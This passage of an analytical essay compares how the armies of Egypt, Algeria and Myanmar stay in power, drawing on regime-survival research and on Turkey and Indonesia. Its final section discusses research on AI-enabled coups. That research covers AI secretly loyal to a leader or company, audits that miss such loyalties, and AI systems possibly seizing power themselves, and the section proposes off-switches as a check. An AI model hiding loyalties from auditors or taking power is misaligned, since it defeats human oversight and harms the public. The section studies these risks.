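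Rotation has drawbacks. An officer who expects to end up in prison has less reason to be loyal than one who expects a pension. If the reports that Haddad fled are right, he took a great many secrets abroad. Rapid turnover also makes it harder for an obvious successor to Tebboune or Chanegriha to emerge.

### Myanmar's army loses ground

After the February 2021 coup, Myanmar's soldiers killed hundreds of demonstrators, and many of the survivors took up arms. Elected members of parliament and their allies formed a rival National Unity Government, which announced its own armed force that May. Some of the ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades trained its recruits. An earlier junta had signed ceasefires with most of its armed opponents around 1989, soon after crushing protests in the cities. This time, the rebels in the hills and the opposition in the towns fought the junta together.

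The Myanmar army's worst defeats began on 27 October 2023, when three ethnic armies attacked across northern Shan State, near the Chinese border. In January 2024 more than 2,000 soldiers surrendered in the border town of Laukkai. That August, at Lashio, the army lost a regional command headquarters for the first time, and in December it lost another at Ann, in Rakhine State. By the end of 2024, the BBC estimated that the army fully controlled only about a fifth of the country, although that included the largest cities.

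The army was also running out of men. Thousands of soldiers and policemen had deserted or defected since the coup, and in December 2023 the junta offered to take back first-time deserters without punishment. Estimates made in 2023 put the army's size at about half the 300,000 or more soldiers that analysts had long assumed.

On 10 February 2024 the junta activated a conscription law that had gone unused since 2010. Men aged 18 to 35 and women aged 18 to 27 became liable for two years' service, or up to five in an emergency. The army began with men and planned to call up about 60,000 a year. Many young people left the country or joined the resistance. In July 2026 Min Aung Hlaing admitted that the loss of young people was hurting the economy but did not link this to conscription, according to ABC News' *Myanmar's president outlines policy road map, criticizes ASEAN peace plan* (2026). He said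 the call-up would continue.

Conscription slowed the army's decline, but China probably did more to stop it. The Chinese government had tolerated the 2023 offensive, partly because it wanted to shut down the online fraud centers along the border. It changed its approach when Lashio fell and the junta looked as if it might collapse. China closed border crossings and pressured the ethnic army that held Lashio, which returned the town to the junta in April 2025. Russia supplied fighter aircraft, drones and training. In the second half of 2025, the army retook several towns on the main road to China. It relied heavily on air strikes, which need far fewer willing soldiers than a ground assault.

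### The election of December 2025 and January 2026

Myanmar's emergency ended on 31 July 2025, after seven six-month extensions, and the junta then held an election on 28 December 2025 and 11 and 25 January 2026. After its defeats in 2015 and 2020, it had restricted who could compete. A party law of January 2023 required national parties to have 100,000 members and to contest half of all constituencies, and it barred people with convictions, such as Aung San Suu Kyi. The National League for Democracy refused to register, and the election commission dissolved it along with 39 other parties. As a result, parties that had won about 85 percent of the elected seats in 2020 were absent. A law of July 2025 made it a crime to disrupt or criticize the election.

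| | Lower house | Upper house |
|---|---|---|
| Elected seats | 330 | 168 |
| Seats filled | 264 | 157 |
| Union Solidarity and Development Party, the army's party | 231 | 108 |
| The same party in 2020 | 26 | 7 |
| Officers appointed by the army chief | 110 | 56 |

Official turnout was 52, 55 and 56 percent in the three rounds, compared with around 70 percent in 2015 and 2020. These figures cover only the places where people could vote. Each of the country's 330 townships has one lower-house seat, and 66 of those seats are empty. Min Aung Hlaing has promised special elections in 2027 in 102 townships, which may include some where part of the voting did take place.

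The election hardly took place in some regions. Officials opened the polls in only two of Chin State's nine townships, where 7,328 party-list votes filled six seats in the upper house. The army's party won four of them with 4,484 votes. In the Irrawaddy delta, almost 2.7 million votes filled the same number of list seats. In Rakhine State, which has about three million people, voters cast fewer than 90,000 list votes because the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group, holds most of the state.

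The junta had also introduced proportional representation for half of the upper house, which observers saw as a way to help the army's party, but the change left the party with fewer seats. The party won 45 percent of the list vote and 45 of 84 list seats. In the ordinary constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes wins, 44 percent of the vote gave it 63 of the 73 seats filled. Proportional representation would have protected the party against another landslide by the National League for Democracy, but it no longer needed that protection because the League had been dissolved.

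The army's party and the officers now have 505 votes together. Amending the constitution takes 499, so they could change the sections that need only a parliamentary vote, including the one on the three ministries, without anyone else's support, as they could after the 2010 election. The most important sections also need a referendum, and if turnout matched 2026, nearly everyone who voted would have to vote yes.

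### A president without his army

Min Aung Hlaing gave up command of the army on 30 March 2026, after fifteen years, and became president on 10 April. His successor as commander-in-chief is Ye Win Oo, a former head of military intelligence. The constitution does not allow one man to hold both jobs, and it gives the president no command over the troops. Than Shwe avoided this problem by retiring from both posts.

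That may explain his interest in the party. DVB's *Min Aung Hlaing joins Union Solidarity and Development Party* (2026) reported that he became a member after the party's congress of 19 and 20 September. The party's spokesman denied rumors of tension between him and the chairman, Khin Yi, whom Min Aung Hlaing had supposedly tried to replace. Khin Yi was the first chairman since 2011 to keep his post at a party congress. The party barred even friendly journalists from the meeting. Outsiders cannot tell whether Min Aung Hlaing tried to take over the party and failed, but he no longer commands troops and would have good reason to want a party that can support him against the current commander.

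His presidency has brought little recognition from his neighbors. He visited several members of ASEAN, including Malaysia in October, in the months before its November summit in Manila. But Myanmar's only representative there was to be the director-general of a foreign ministry department, according to DVB's *Myanmar regime excluded from 49th ASEAN Summit* (2026). Two groups that campaign on Myanmar had accused the army of air strikes during and after a visit by ASEAN's envoy at the end of October.

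ASEAN may be softening, though. On 15 November its leaders said they might gradually restore Myanmar's full representation if it made progress on their peace plan. Three days later Min Aung Hlaing told parliament he was reconsidering Myanmar's relationship with ASEAN, according to Reuters' *Myanmar’s army-backed leader says he is reconsidering ASEAN relationship* (2026). He also announced a peace conference for February 2027 and said he aimed to end the fighting within his five-year term. His government says it has already held talks with 13 ethnic armed groups.

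He needs China more than he needs ASEAN. In July he announced that the government would go ahead with the Myitsone dam, which Thein Sein had suspended in 2011. The dam would send most of its electricity to China.

### Three successions

Each of the three countries will have to choose a president between 2029 and 2031.

| | Egypt | Algeria | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, age in December 2026 | Sisi, 72 | Tebboune, 81 | Min Aung Hlaing, 70 |
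| Term ends | April 2030 | September 2029 | 2031 |
| Can he stand again? | Only if the constitution changes | No, and the constitution forbids changing this rule | Once |
| How the army prepares | A plan to train candidates at the Military Academy | No public plan; frequent changes of commander | A party with a large majority and a quarter of parliament |

Egypt's army has the least to fear from armed opponents and is the only one of the three with a public plan for choosing future presidents. The plan is weak because it depends on Sisi, who announced it himself. It will look like a trick if he changes his mind about leaving, and his successor can abolish it. Mubarak also tried to arrange his succession, and his generals were among those who objected.

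Algeria's army also controls the country's whole territory, and it has chosen presidents without any formal scheme since 1962. Its difficulty is succession, because the president and the army chief are both 81. In 1979 the generals agreed on Bendjedid within weeks of Boumediene's death, but the regional commanders at the time had known each other since the independence war. Today's officers replace one another every year or two, and sometimes jail one another, so they may find it harder to agree.

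Myanmar's generals again have a civilian facade, with a parliament, a ruling party and a president in civilian clothes, but they control less of the country than in 2011, when most of it was at least nominally under their government. A succession is also more likely to involve soldiers directly in Myanmar than in Egypt or Algeria, because the party, the presidency and the army now have three different heads. In 2031 the officers in parliament, all chosen by Ye Win Oo or whoever commands the army by then, will nominate a candidate for president.

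## 1999 to 2026: What research says about how long military rule lasts

Scholars have long known that military dictatorships are short-lived, and since 1999 they have had a well-known theory of why. In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, the American political scientist Barbara Geddes (1999) compared the lifespans of 163 authoritarian regimes in 94 countries. Among regimes that had ended, military regimes, in which a group of officers decides who will lead, had lasted 8.8 years on average. Personalist regimes, in which neither an army nor a party can restrain the ruler, had lasted 15.1 years, and single-party regimes 22.7.

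Even the 8.8-year average overstates how long military regimes last, because Geddes left out regimes that lasted less than three years, and the great majority of those were military. Eric Nordlinger included them in a similar calculation in 1977 and got an average of five years.

### Why officers go back to the barracks

Geddes explains this by arguing that officers have different goals from other rulers. Studies of armies around the world find that most professional soldiers care more about the army's survival and effectiveness than about anything else, though soldiers' politics follow no common pattern. For these soldiers, the worst outcome is a civil war in which one part of the army fights another.

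She presents this as a game between a majority of officers who would rather stay in the barracks and a minority who would like to govern. In each box below, the first number is the majority's payoff and the second is the minority's. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| | Minority tries to govern | Minority stays in barracks |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority tries to govern** | 4, 5 | 0, −10 |
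| **Majority stays in barracks** | 3, −20 | 5, 4 |

Each faction does best by doing whatever the other does. A minority that attempts a coup alone risks court martial and execution. A majority that seizes power over the minority's resistance gets to govern, but with a divided army. So the army tends to enter or leave power as a whole, and a small group that moves first can often bring the rest with it. Plotters in Spain tried this in February 1981 by seizing the parliament. Geddes thinks most officers would have gone along if King Juan Carlos had not telephoned the regional commanders to say he would resist.

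The same reasoning explains why soldiers leave office. Officers who govern have to take sides on wages, strikes and the succession. When these quarrels threaten to split the army, most officers prefer to go back to the barracks together. They lose little by leaving, since all but the most senior can usually keep their careers, and nervous new governments often raise their pay.

Unlike military officers, party officials cannot return to the barracks if their regime falls. In Geddes's corresponding game-theory model of single-party regimes, a faction excluded from office still gets some benefits while its party rules, but gets nothing once the party falls. Ordinary members therefore stay out of leadership struggles and wait to see who wins.

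The record of economic crises fits her account. In the year before military regimes fell, income per head grew by an average of 0.4 percent. Before single-party regimes fell, it dropped by about 4 percent, so they generally withstood worse economic conditions. All fourteen military regimes in power just before the 1979 oil crisis had fallen by 1988. Burma's economy was in far worse shape than theirs that year, but its army moved into government.

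Greece, Argentina and Brazil show what withdrawal usually looks like. Greece's junta, in power since 1967, backed a coup in Cyprus in July 1974 that brought on a Turkish invasion. The senior commanders saw that the army was unfit for a war with Turkey and called a civilian politician, Konstantinos Karamanlis, home from Paris to form a government. Argentina's officers spent months before their 1976 coup working out how to share power, but the rules they agreed on at times almost paralyzed the government. After the defeat in the Falklands, the navy and air force walked out of the junta. Brazil's officers left slowly and on better terms, with an amnesty in 1979 and an indirect election that produced a civilian president in 1985, after 21 years. Some scholars concluded that armies leaving from a position of strength could secure lasting privileges. Geddes doubted that the privileges would last,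 arguing that once soldiers have gone home, an amnesty protects them only if they can credibly threaten to use force again.

### The odds of lasting sixty years

A simple calculation shows how far the three armies are from this pattern. If a regime faces the same risk of ending at every age, and regimes last *m* years on average, the chance that one survives *t* years is *e* to the power of −*t*/*m*. With an average of nine years, about one regime in 800 would last 60 years, and with Geddes's 8.8 years, about one in 900 would.

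Her figure of 8.8 years covers the 31 military regimes that had ended but not the four still in power. The standard correction adds up all the years that regimes of one type had spent in power, including those still running, and divides by the number that ended. The last two columns below apply this correction to her data.

| Type | Ended by 1998 | Still in power in 1998 | Years in power per ending | Chance of reaching 60 years |
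|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 31, after 8.8 years on average | 4, aged 7.3 on average | 9.7 | 1 in 470 |
| Personalist | 43, after 15.1 years | 8, aged 18.8 | 18.6 | 1 in 25 |
| Single-party | 17, after 22.7 years | 17, aged 35.1 | 57.8 | 1 in 3 |

The correction barely changes the result for military regimes but greatly changes the one for single-party regimes, half of which were still in power. The single-party figure is somewhat too favorable because the data begin in 1946. Some of these regimes, such as the Soviet Union's, were already decades old by then, and similar ones that had failed earlier are missing.

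At the military rate, the expected number of regimes lasting sixty years in a sample of 35 is less than 0.1, so three would be almost impossible to explain by luck. This calculation assumes a constant risk of losing power, which is unrealistic because regimes that survive their first years are usually sturdier. Still, no plausible adjustment would make sixty years ordinary for a junta. Either these armies found ways to greatly reduce the risk, or they do not belong in the first row.

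### How the coding changes the answer

Geddes classified regimes that changed type by their later period, which was usually the more stable one. If a junta's leader built a party and pushed his colleagues aside, she no longer counted the regime as purely military. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe how a regime worked for most of its life, but armies that found a way to stay in power tend to drop out of the military average as a result. Some of the gap between 8.8 and 22.7 years comes from this sorting.

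*New Data Set*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, updates Geddes's earlier data with more precise dates and covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who can influence policy. One dictator may replace another without ending the regime, as Mubarak replaced Sadat. The regime ends if an opponent wins an election and takes office, if force brings in a government with different rules, or if the rulers change the rules about who can lead. By these definitions, military regimes failed at a rate of about 13 percent a year.

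Geddes and her co-authors count Egypt as one regime from 1952 to Mubarak's fall in 2011. They class it as a hybrid on the party side because the ruling party was entrenched in the bureaucracy and gave ambitious people across the country a way to rise. They place it close to personalist rule, however, because presidents had gathered so much power. Their coding therefore does not treat Egypt in this period as a military regime, even though its army overthrew two presidents in three years.

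In the data, Algeria and Myanmar each have two regimes. Algeria's first lasted from 1962 to the coup of January 1992, and Myanmar's from 1962 to the coup of September 1988. The second regime in each country was still in power when the data ended in 2010. Whether Myanmar's ended after that depends on which rule is applied. An opposition party won the November 2015 election and took office, which normally marks the end of a regime. But a country also counts as autocratic if the army dictates policy in important areas, and Myanmar's army still ran three ministries.

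Divided this way, the record is less surprising. At the military rate in the table above, about one regime in 14 would last the 26 years of Burma's first regime, and one in 22 would last the 30 years of Algeria's. A sample of 35 should include one or two of each. Only Egypt's 59 years are still far more than that rate would predict, and Geddes and her co-authors do not class Egypt with the military regimes.

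Datasets of regimes don't explain why the same army was there to set up the next regime each time. For example, the widely used Polity dataset, maintained by the Center for Systemic Peace, dates Egypt's change of regime to 12 February 2011, while noting that governing authority stayed with the military junta. The length of military rule also changes if the count starts at the most recent coup. Elischer lists the armies that entrenched themselves by coup in Algeria in 1992, Egypt in 2013 and Myanmar in 2021. Counting from 2021, Myanmar's army has been in power for less than six years.

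Geddes, Wright and Frantz also estimated Egypt's chance of becoming a democracy after 2011. About two in three collapses of party-based regimes since the Cold War had led to democracy, so they gave Egypt a baseline chance of 67 percent. They warned that this was too hopeful, because fewer than one in five regimes that fell to force, including popular uprisings, had given way to democracy. The lower figure was the better guide, but it covers only regimes that fell, and the most important part of Egypt's regime, the military, survived.

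### Strongmen, colleagues and fear of the next ruler

Nam Kyu Kim and Alex Kroeger showed in *Regime and Leader Instability Under Two Forms of Military Rule* that only collegial regimes are fragile in this way. These regimes were more likely than others to give way to democracy, but no more likely to give way to new dictatorships. Their leaders were also more likely than other autocrats to lose office, both by ordinary succession and by force. When officers did use force, they usually replaced the leader and kept the regime. Geddes's theory implies these findings, since only a group that can restrain its leader can also decide to return to the barracks.

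Regimes dominated by one man seldom outlive him. Of the 51 personalist regimes in Geddes's 1999 data, only four survived for more than a short time after the dictator died or lost power, and three of those passed to a son or son-in-law. Such dictators tend to get rid of anyone able enough to succeed them. Nasser, Mubarak, Ne Win and Than Shwe also dominated their colleagues, but that alone would not explain why army rule lasted in Egypt and Burma. Egypt's presidency passed smoothly to another officer in 1970 and 1981, Algeria's did in 1979, and Burma's army took over directly when Ne Win's party collapsed. The three armies seem to have had the stability of one-man rule while a strongman was in power, and an officer corps that could replace him afterwards.

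Another objection is to the idea that officers and party officials play different games. In *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, Beatriz Magaloni offers a single theory for all dictatorships. A dictator's allies support him for a share of power and will turn on him if they expect to lose it, so he needs them to believe he will keep sharing it. A party that controls careers can make that promise believable. Her theory fits countries like Egypt, where it is hard to say which of Geddes's games the officers were playing. A general who expected to become a provincial governor or a company director had a stake in the regime much like a party official's.

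Alexandre Debs argues that a military dictator who expects to lose power should prefer democracy to another dictatorship, because a new dictator has more reason to jail, exile or kill him. A fallen general knows how to use force, which makes him dangerous to a ruler who holds office by force. An elected government depends less on force and can more safely leave him alone. The figures that Geddes and colleagues report are consistent with this argument.

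| Share of ousted leaders who avoided exile, prison and death | After a new dictatorship took over | After democratization |
|---|---|---|
| Military regimes | 37% | 63% |
| Party-based regimes | 36% | 80% |
| Personalist regimes | 16% | 36% |

These figures cover only what happened immediately after the leader lost office, so they miss trials that came years later. They also can't show that democracy caused the milder treatment, since rulers who negotiate their exit tend both to be followed by democracy and to be treated more mildly.

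Leaders in the three countries had reason to fear their own side, which detained Naguib, Ben Bella and Ne Win. On Debs's reasoning, this should have made democracy attractive to them, but they found other kinds of protection. Algeria's generals had their amnesty decree, and Than Shwe had the immunity clause in his constitution. He has lived quietly since 2011 under an army that stayed in charge and had no quarrel with him. A civilian facade gave him roughly the safety that Debs expects from democracy, without the army giving up its power.

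The facade also changes the purpose of elections. Geddes and colleagues found that outgoing military rulers stood as candidates in only 19 percent of the elections that ended their regimes, while ruling parties did so in 83 percent of theirs. Most juntas had no party and were leaving power. But officers in Algeria, Myanmar and Egypt ran for office, as Zeroual did in 1995, Thein Sein in 2010 and Sisi in 2014.

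### Other explanations for the three armies

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that regimes which begin in violent social revolution last unusually long. Revolutionaries attack powerful interests at home and abroad, which provokes civil war or invasion. If they survive, the fighting leaves them with a close-knit leadership, a strong, loyal army, and few organizations that could oppose them. Algeria fits this theory only in part. Its war against France lasted almost eight years, most of the European settlers, who had dominated the economy, left in 1962, and no other organization in the new country rivaled the army. But the war did not unite Algeria's leaders. They fought one another in the summer of independence, the army overthrew the first president three years later, and in December 1967 the chief of staff, Tahar Zbiri, sent tanks toward Algiers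 in a failed coup.

The theory does not cover Egypt. The Free Officers were a small group of conspirators who had not led a popular revolt or won a war, but their regime outlasted Algeria's first one by almost thirty years.

In *Making Enemies* (2003), Mary Callahan also begins her explanation of military rule in Burma with war, but with the wars that followed independence. Communists rebelled within months of independence in 1948, and the army lost close to half its men when Karen units mutinied the next year. Chinese Nationalist troops, driven out of China by Mao's victory, then settled in the Shan hills and resisted the army's attempts to expel them. Officers responded by rebuilding the army from the center, with a stronger war office, their own training schools, shops and propaganda, and study missions abroad. By the late 1950s the army was the only organization that worked across most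 of the country, and its officers had come to see large parts of the population as possible enemies.

This account convincingly explains why no civilian body could stand up to the army in 1962. It also helps to explain 1988, when officers who had spent their careers on counterinsurgency ordered troops to fire on students. But insurgency doesn't always lead to military rule. Colombia has had only elected governments since 1958, despite half a century of fighting guerrillas. India has faced armed revolts in its northeast since the 1950s, and its army has never taken power. Callahan's argument depends on the weakness of Burma's parties and civil service as much as on the wars.

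Opponents of the three armies have often been divided. Egypt's liberals supported the 2013 coup because they feared the Muslim Brotherhood more than the generals. In Algeria in 1992, many secular people, including trade unionists and feminists, wanted the army to keep the Islamists out of power. Myanmar's ethnic armies distrusted politicians from the Bamar majority, including Aung San Suu Kyi's party, which helped the junta sign ceasefires with them after 1989.

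But the opposition also failed when it was united, as Burma's voters were in 1990 and the Algerian parties that met in Rome were in 1995. Divisions made coups easier to carry out and more popular at the start, but they don't explain how an army stays in power when most of the country wants it gone.

Foreign support does even less to explain all three cases. Egypt's army had generous patrons, but Myanmar's junta lasted for years under Western sanctions, and Algeria bought its Russian weapons with its own oil money. Outside help probably mattered most at particular moments, such as Egypt's debt relief in the 1990s and China's recent rescue of Myanmar's army.

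Battera notes that Egypt's commanders had a standing council and Algeria's did not. This difference applies better to how armies intervene than to how long they rule. Egypt's council acted together against Mubarak in 2011, whereas in Algeria in 2019 one general made the demands and the rest of the high command backed him. Battera adds that Algeria's army changed its approach to civilian institutions after 1999, but Egypt's did not after 2011.

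We can't tell from this which arrangement lasts longer, because both armies are still in power. Geddes's game suggests that a council might help officers give up power together as easily as it helps them keep it. Algeria's factions have survived without a council, perhaps because the losers of their quarrels retired or went to prison without taking regiments with them, as Lamari did in 2004 and Mediène in 2015. Zbiri's revolt in 1967 was the last time Algerian army units fought each other over who should rule.

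### Two armies that lost their hold

All of these explanations come from studying armies that stayed in power. Anything those armies have in common will look like a cause of their survival, even if armies that lost power had it too. Turkey and Indonesia, where the army lost power, are useful for checking this.

Turkey's army overthrew governments in 1960 and 1980 and forced others out in 1971 and 1997. From 1961 the constitution provided for a National Security Council, where commanders told cabinets what they expected. That year officers also founded a pension fund, OYAK, which became one of the country's largest business groups and a partner of Renault. The 1982 constitution, which the generals commissioned, gave them immunity and made their leader, Kenan Evren, president for seven years. Cook compared this system with Egypt's and Algeria's in his book on ruling without governing.

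The difference showed in 1983, when the party the generals preferred, led by a retired general, came third even though they had vetted the parties. Turkey's generals let the winner, Turgut Özal, form a government, whereas Myanmar's threw out the result after a similar surprise in 1990. Over the next two decades, elections decided who governed Turkey, within limits, and in 2002 voters brought in the Justice and Development Party, which had roots in political Islam.

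Turkey was then trying to join the European Union, which wanted the army out of politics. The new government and its predecessor used that demand to turn the security council into an advisory body with a civilian secretary-general. In April 2007 the general staff posted a statement on its website warning against the ruling party's candidate for president. The government called an early election, the party won 47 percent of the vote, and its candidate became president. Prosecutors later put hundreds of officers on trial for plotting coups, partly on fabricated evidence.

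In July 2016 a faction of the army attempted a real coup. The plotters held the chief of staff hostage, but other commanders opposed them, police and crowds fought back, and the attempt collapsed by morning. The government then dismissed nearly half of the country's generals and admirals. Voters had already repealed Evren's immunity in a 2010 referendum, and a court sentenced him to life imprisonment in 2014, when he was 96. OYAK kept its companies through both the prosecution and the dismissals.

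Indonesia's army had even more in common with Myanmar's. It grew out of the independence war against the Dutch in the 1940s, and under Suharto, a general who took power in the mid-1960s, it claimed a permanent role in politics as well as defense. Officers governed provinces and ran businesses. The regime's party, Golkar, won every election, and the army held up to a fifth of the seats in parliament. Many observers think Myanmar's generals followed this model when they reserved a quarter of the seats for the military.

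Suharto fell in May 1998, after the Asian financial crisis wrecked the economy and riots killed about a thousand people in Jakarta. The army was split between its commander, Wiranto, and Suharto's son-in-law, Prabowo Subianto. Wiranto stayed loyal to the constitution and let the civilian vice-president take over. The new president removed Prabowo from his command the next day.

The officers then gave up most of their political powers within six years. They stopped backing Golkar and accepted a cut to 38 seats in parliament, which they left in 2004. A law passed that year required the state to take over the army's businesses, but it did so only in part. Reformist officers thought that Suharto had used the army for his own purposes and ruined its reputation. They cared more about repairing the army than about keeping his regime, much as Geddes would expect.

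Indonesia's army still has political influence. It refused to help President Abdurrahman Wahid when he tried to dissolve the legislature in 2001, and he lost office. Prabowo Subianto, a former general, won the presidency in 2024, and in March 2025 parliament let serving officers hold posts in more civilian agencies. But an elected president can now dismiss the army's commander, and the army no longer decides who may run for office.

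The table sets the five armies side by side.

| | Egypt | Algeria | Myanmar | Turkey | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army with roots in an independence war | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Party under officers' patronage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it lost | Yes, until 1998 |
| Posts or seats reserved by law | Yes, since 2012 | Few | Yes | Yes, until 2001–04 | Yes, until 2004 |
| Income from its own companies | Large | Small | Large | Large | Moderate |
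| Still dominant in December 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Parties, reserved posts, military companies and wartime origins appear on both sides of the last row, so none of them is enough on its own to keep an army in power. They may still help, since Turkey's army kept its hold for four decades and Indonesia's for three, far longer than the average junta.

One difference between the two groups is how long the armies let their opponents govern. In Turkey, a party the army disliked had been in office for more than four years when the generals challenged it in 2007, and had used that time to rewrite the rules and win over voters. Algeria's generals never let the Islamists form a government, and Egypt's removed Morsi after a year. Myanmar's constitution gave the officers a veto over amendments, so the elected government could not rewrite the rules as Turkey's had. The army overthrew it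 on the day its second parliament was due to meet.

The other difference is how united the army was during the crisis. The commanders of the Algerian, Egyptian and Myanmar armies led the coups of 1992, 2013 and 2021, and nearly all their troops followed. Only a faction of Turkey's military joined the 2016 coup attempt, and Indonesia's high command was divided in 1998. This supports Geddes, but the reasoning can easily become circular, since an army looks united after a successful coup partly because the coup succeeded. Egypt's army might have looked divided if the crowds of July 2013 had supported Morsi.

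Turkey in 2007 is harder for her theory to explain. The general staff was publicly united that April, and the opposition had brought huge crowds into the streets against the government. Even so, the army lost after threatening a coup that it did not carry out.

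## 2025 to 2026: Which survival techniques an AI-operated force could copy

Officers who seize a country still need soldiers to carry out their orders, civil servants to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence, because a ruler whose machines do the fighting, paperwork and labor no longer needs anyone's cooperation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that a dictator's helpers can abandon or overthrow him, but not if AI that obeys him runs the main functions of the state.

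This check mattered in Algeria in 2019, when the army chief could not be sure that his conscripts would fire on the marchers. He would have had no such doubt about a commander-controlled force.

### Three routes to a coup

Davidson and his co-authors describe three developments that would make a coup easier. All of them assume AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025.

The most direct technique is to build AI that is loyal to one leader. A ruler has to win his officers' loyalty and keep it, but developers could build a system to obey him from the start. This probably wouldn't happen by default, because people would press for military systems that follow the law. But the head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, existing military systems follow instructions, and governments could rush new ones into service under threat of war. A leader would not need the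 whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that a tenth of an automated force could be enough if the rest did nothing.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve one government while secretly working for someone else. The authors think the person most likely to arrange this is an executive at a leading AI company. If the company's own AI secretly obeyed the executive, it could pass that loyalty on to the systems it helped to build, including military ones. In 2025 they thought it would be very hard to give a prominent system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) has since shown, using models built for the purpose, that auditors who see only a model's outward behavior can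 miss hidden loyalties.

The remaining danger is that a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. Rising costs could drive most developers out, governments could merge the rest into one project, and companies could reserve their most dangerous systems for senior staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system. That system would replace the many conspirators a coup normally needs.

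So far, such advantages have been short-lived. In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave only selected organizations access. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's own researchers, reported that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, a model with strong abilities of the same kind. It is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article, expresses surprise that American companies can't pull away despite having so much more computing power and money. On Forethought's argument, though, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap once AI speeds up its own development.

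### Objections

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that other people would have AI too and could use it against the plotters. Davidson replied that this does not help much against a head of state. The president decides which software runs on the army's robots, and his opponents can't install their own.

Filan also pointed out that a system capable of hiding its loyalty to a company could also be hiding aims of its own, so an executive who built one should fear it. Davidson thought the company could reassure itself with better tests than outsiders have. But he conceded that plotters would have to push their AI into the armed forces faster than their rivals did, and that executives who worried about losing control of it might hesitate. Executives without that worry could still succeed for a while. Forethought's paper notes that the systems might then take power for themselves,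 in which case a force that looked commander-controlled would have been self-directed all along.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI could make authoritarian states less secure, because AI agents lack the feelings that lead people to support a regime or fear its punishments. Their "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense, and they could break the law or undermine the ruler. This gives a ruler good reason to distrust systems he can't check, but Forethought's argument requires only that they obey. Armies have ruled with millions of conscripts who obeyed out of fear of a court martial rather than loyalty.

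Davidson thinks the technical obstacles to building in a hidden loyalty are considerable, mainly for companies. A better test might reveal the loyalty years later. An automated army would also use hundreds of different systems to run different equipment, and he doesn't know whether anyone could make them all secretly loyal to the same master. A president has an easier task because he can openly demand loyal systems and claim a legal right to them.

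He could also try to remove the safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors argue that a government can't rewrite a supplier's contract terms on its own, and that other powerful people would resist losing their say. They also think many people who would take an easy chance of power would not work hard to create one. But their safeguards are meant for democracies. Davidson thinks autocratic countries such as China and Russia face a very large risk, and he admits that preventing it there sometimes feels hopeless. The same presumably applies to Egypt, Algeria and Myanmar, where the bodies that would have to object already answer to the president or the army.

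A force that takes power must also keep it. Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic government because much of society would not cooperate with the junta. He thinks powerful enough AI could replace the people who refused. In Finer's terms, that would make up for an army's lack of administrators but would not give it a right to govern, and the three armies used most of their techniques to make up for lacking that right. Unless attributed to a source, judgments about whether an AI-operated force would need these techniques, or could copy them, are inferences from the armies' history.

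### Civilian facade

A facade needs real people who have their own reasons for taking part. Algeria's generals wanted a civilian whom foreign governments knew, and Bouteflika made them bargain to get him. The commander of an AI-operated force would still want such a civilian, or want to pass as one himself, as Sisi does. Davidson expects such a ruler to use no more force than necessary, because it would help him if people still saw his rule as legitimate. A self-directed force would need a facade more, because banks, courts and foreign ministries deal with people, and a person would have to sign for it.

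AI can already help run a small facade. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to a front called the Social Research Center, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Russian operatives appeared to control the center through an invented person. It claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and it hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what it published appeared to be these researchers' original work. The operatives used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they used it mostly to write reports to their superiors.

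The human staff made the center believable. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had described a cruder front, the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an Israel-based community of experts. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles under its experts' names were copies of work published elsewhere, which anyone could have discovered with a search engine.

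The researchers in Latin America did not need to know who employed them, so an AI could have employed them just as easily. It would be harder for an AI to hide behind a presidency than a think tank, because ministers expect to meet the people who give them orders and would notice if they never did. AI also seems unlikely to make a facade more convincing abroad, where Min Aung Hlaing has struggled because neighboring countries know who he is.

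The best test of civilian control is whether the force obeys orders it opposes. Myanmar's army failed this test in 2011, when it ignored President Thein Sein's order to stop fighting in Kachin State. Forethought proposes that autonomous weapons have an off-switch that works independently of the AI's judgment. If someone outside the chain of command tested that switch regularly and in public, a facade of civilian control would be much harder to maintain.

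### Ruling party

Geddes, Wright and Frantz argue that officers build parties largely to protect themselves from other officers. A commander whose weapons obeyed only him would have no such rivals, so he would not need a party for that purpose.

Parties also bind civilians to a regime with government jobs and other favors. AI would make this harder, because a state that had automated its offices would have fewer jobs to hand out. It could give people money instead, but a pension paid to everyone does not create a group that would lose its privileges if the ruler fell.

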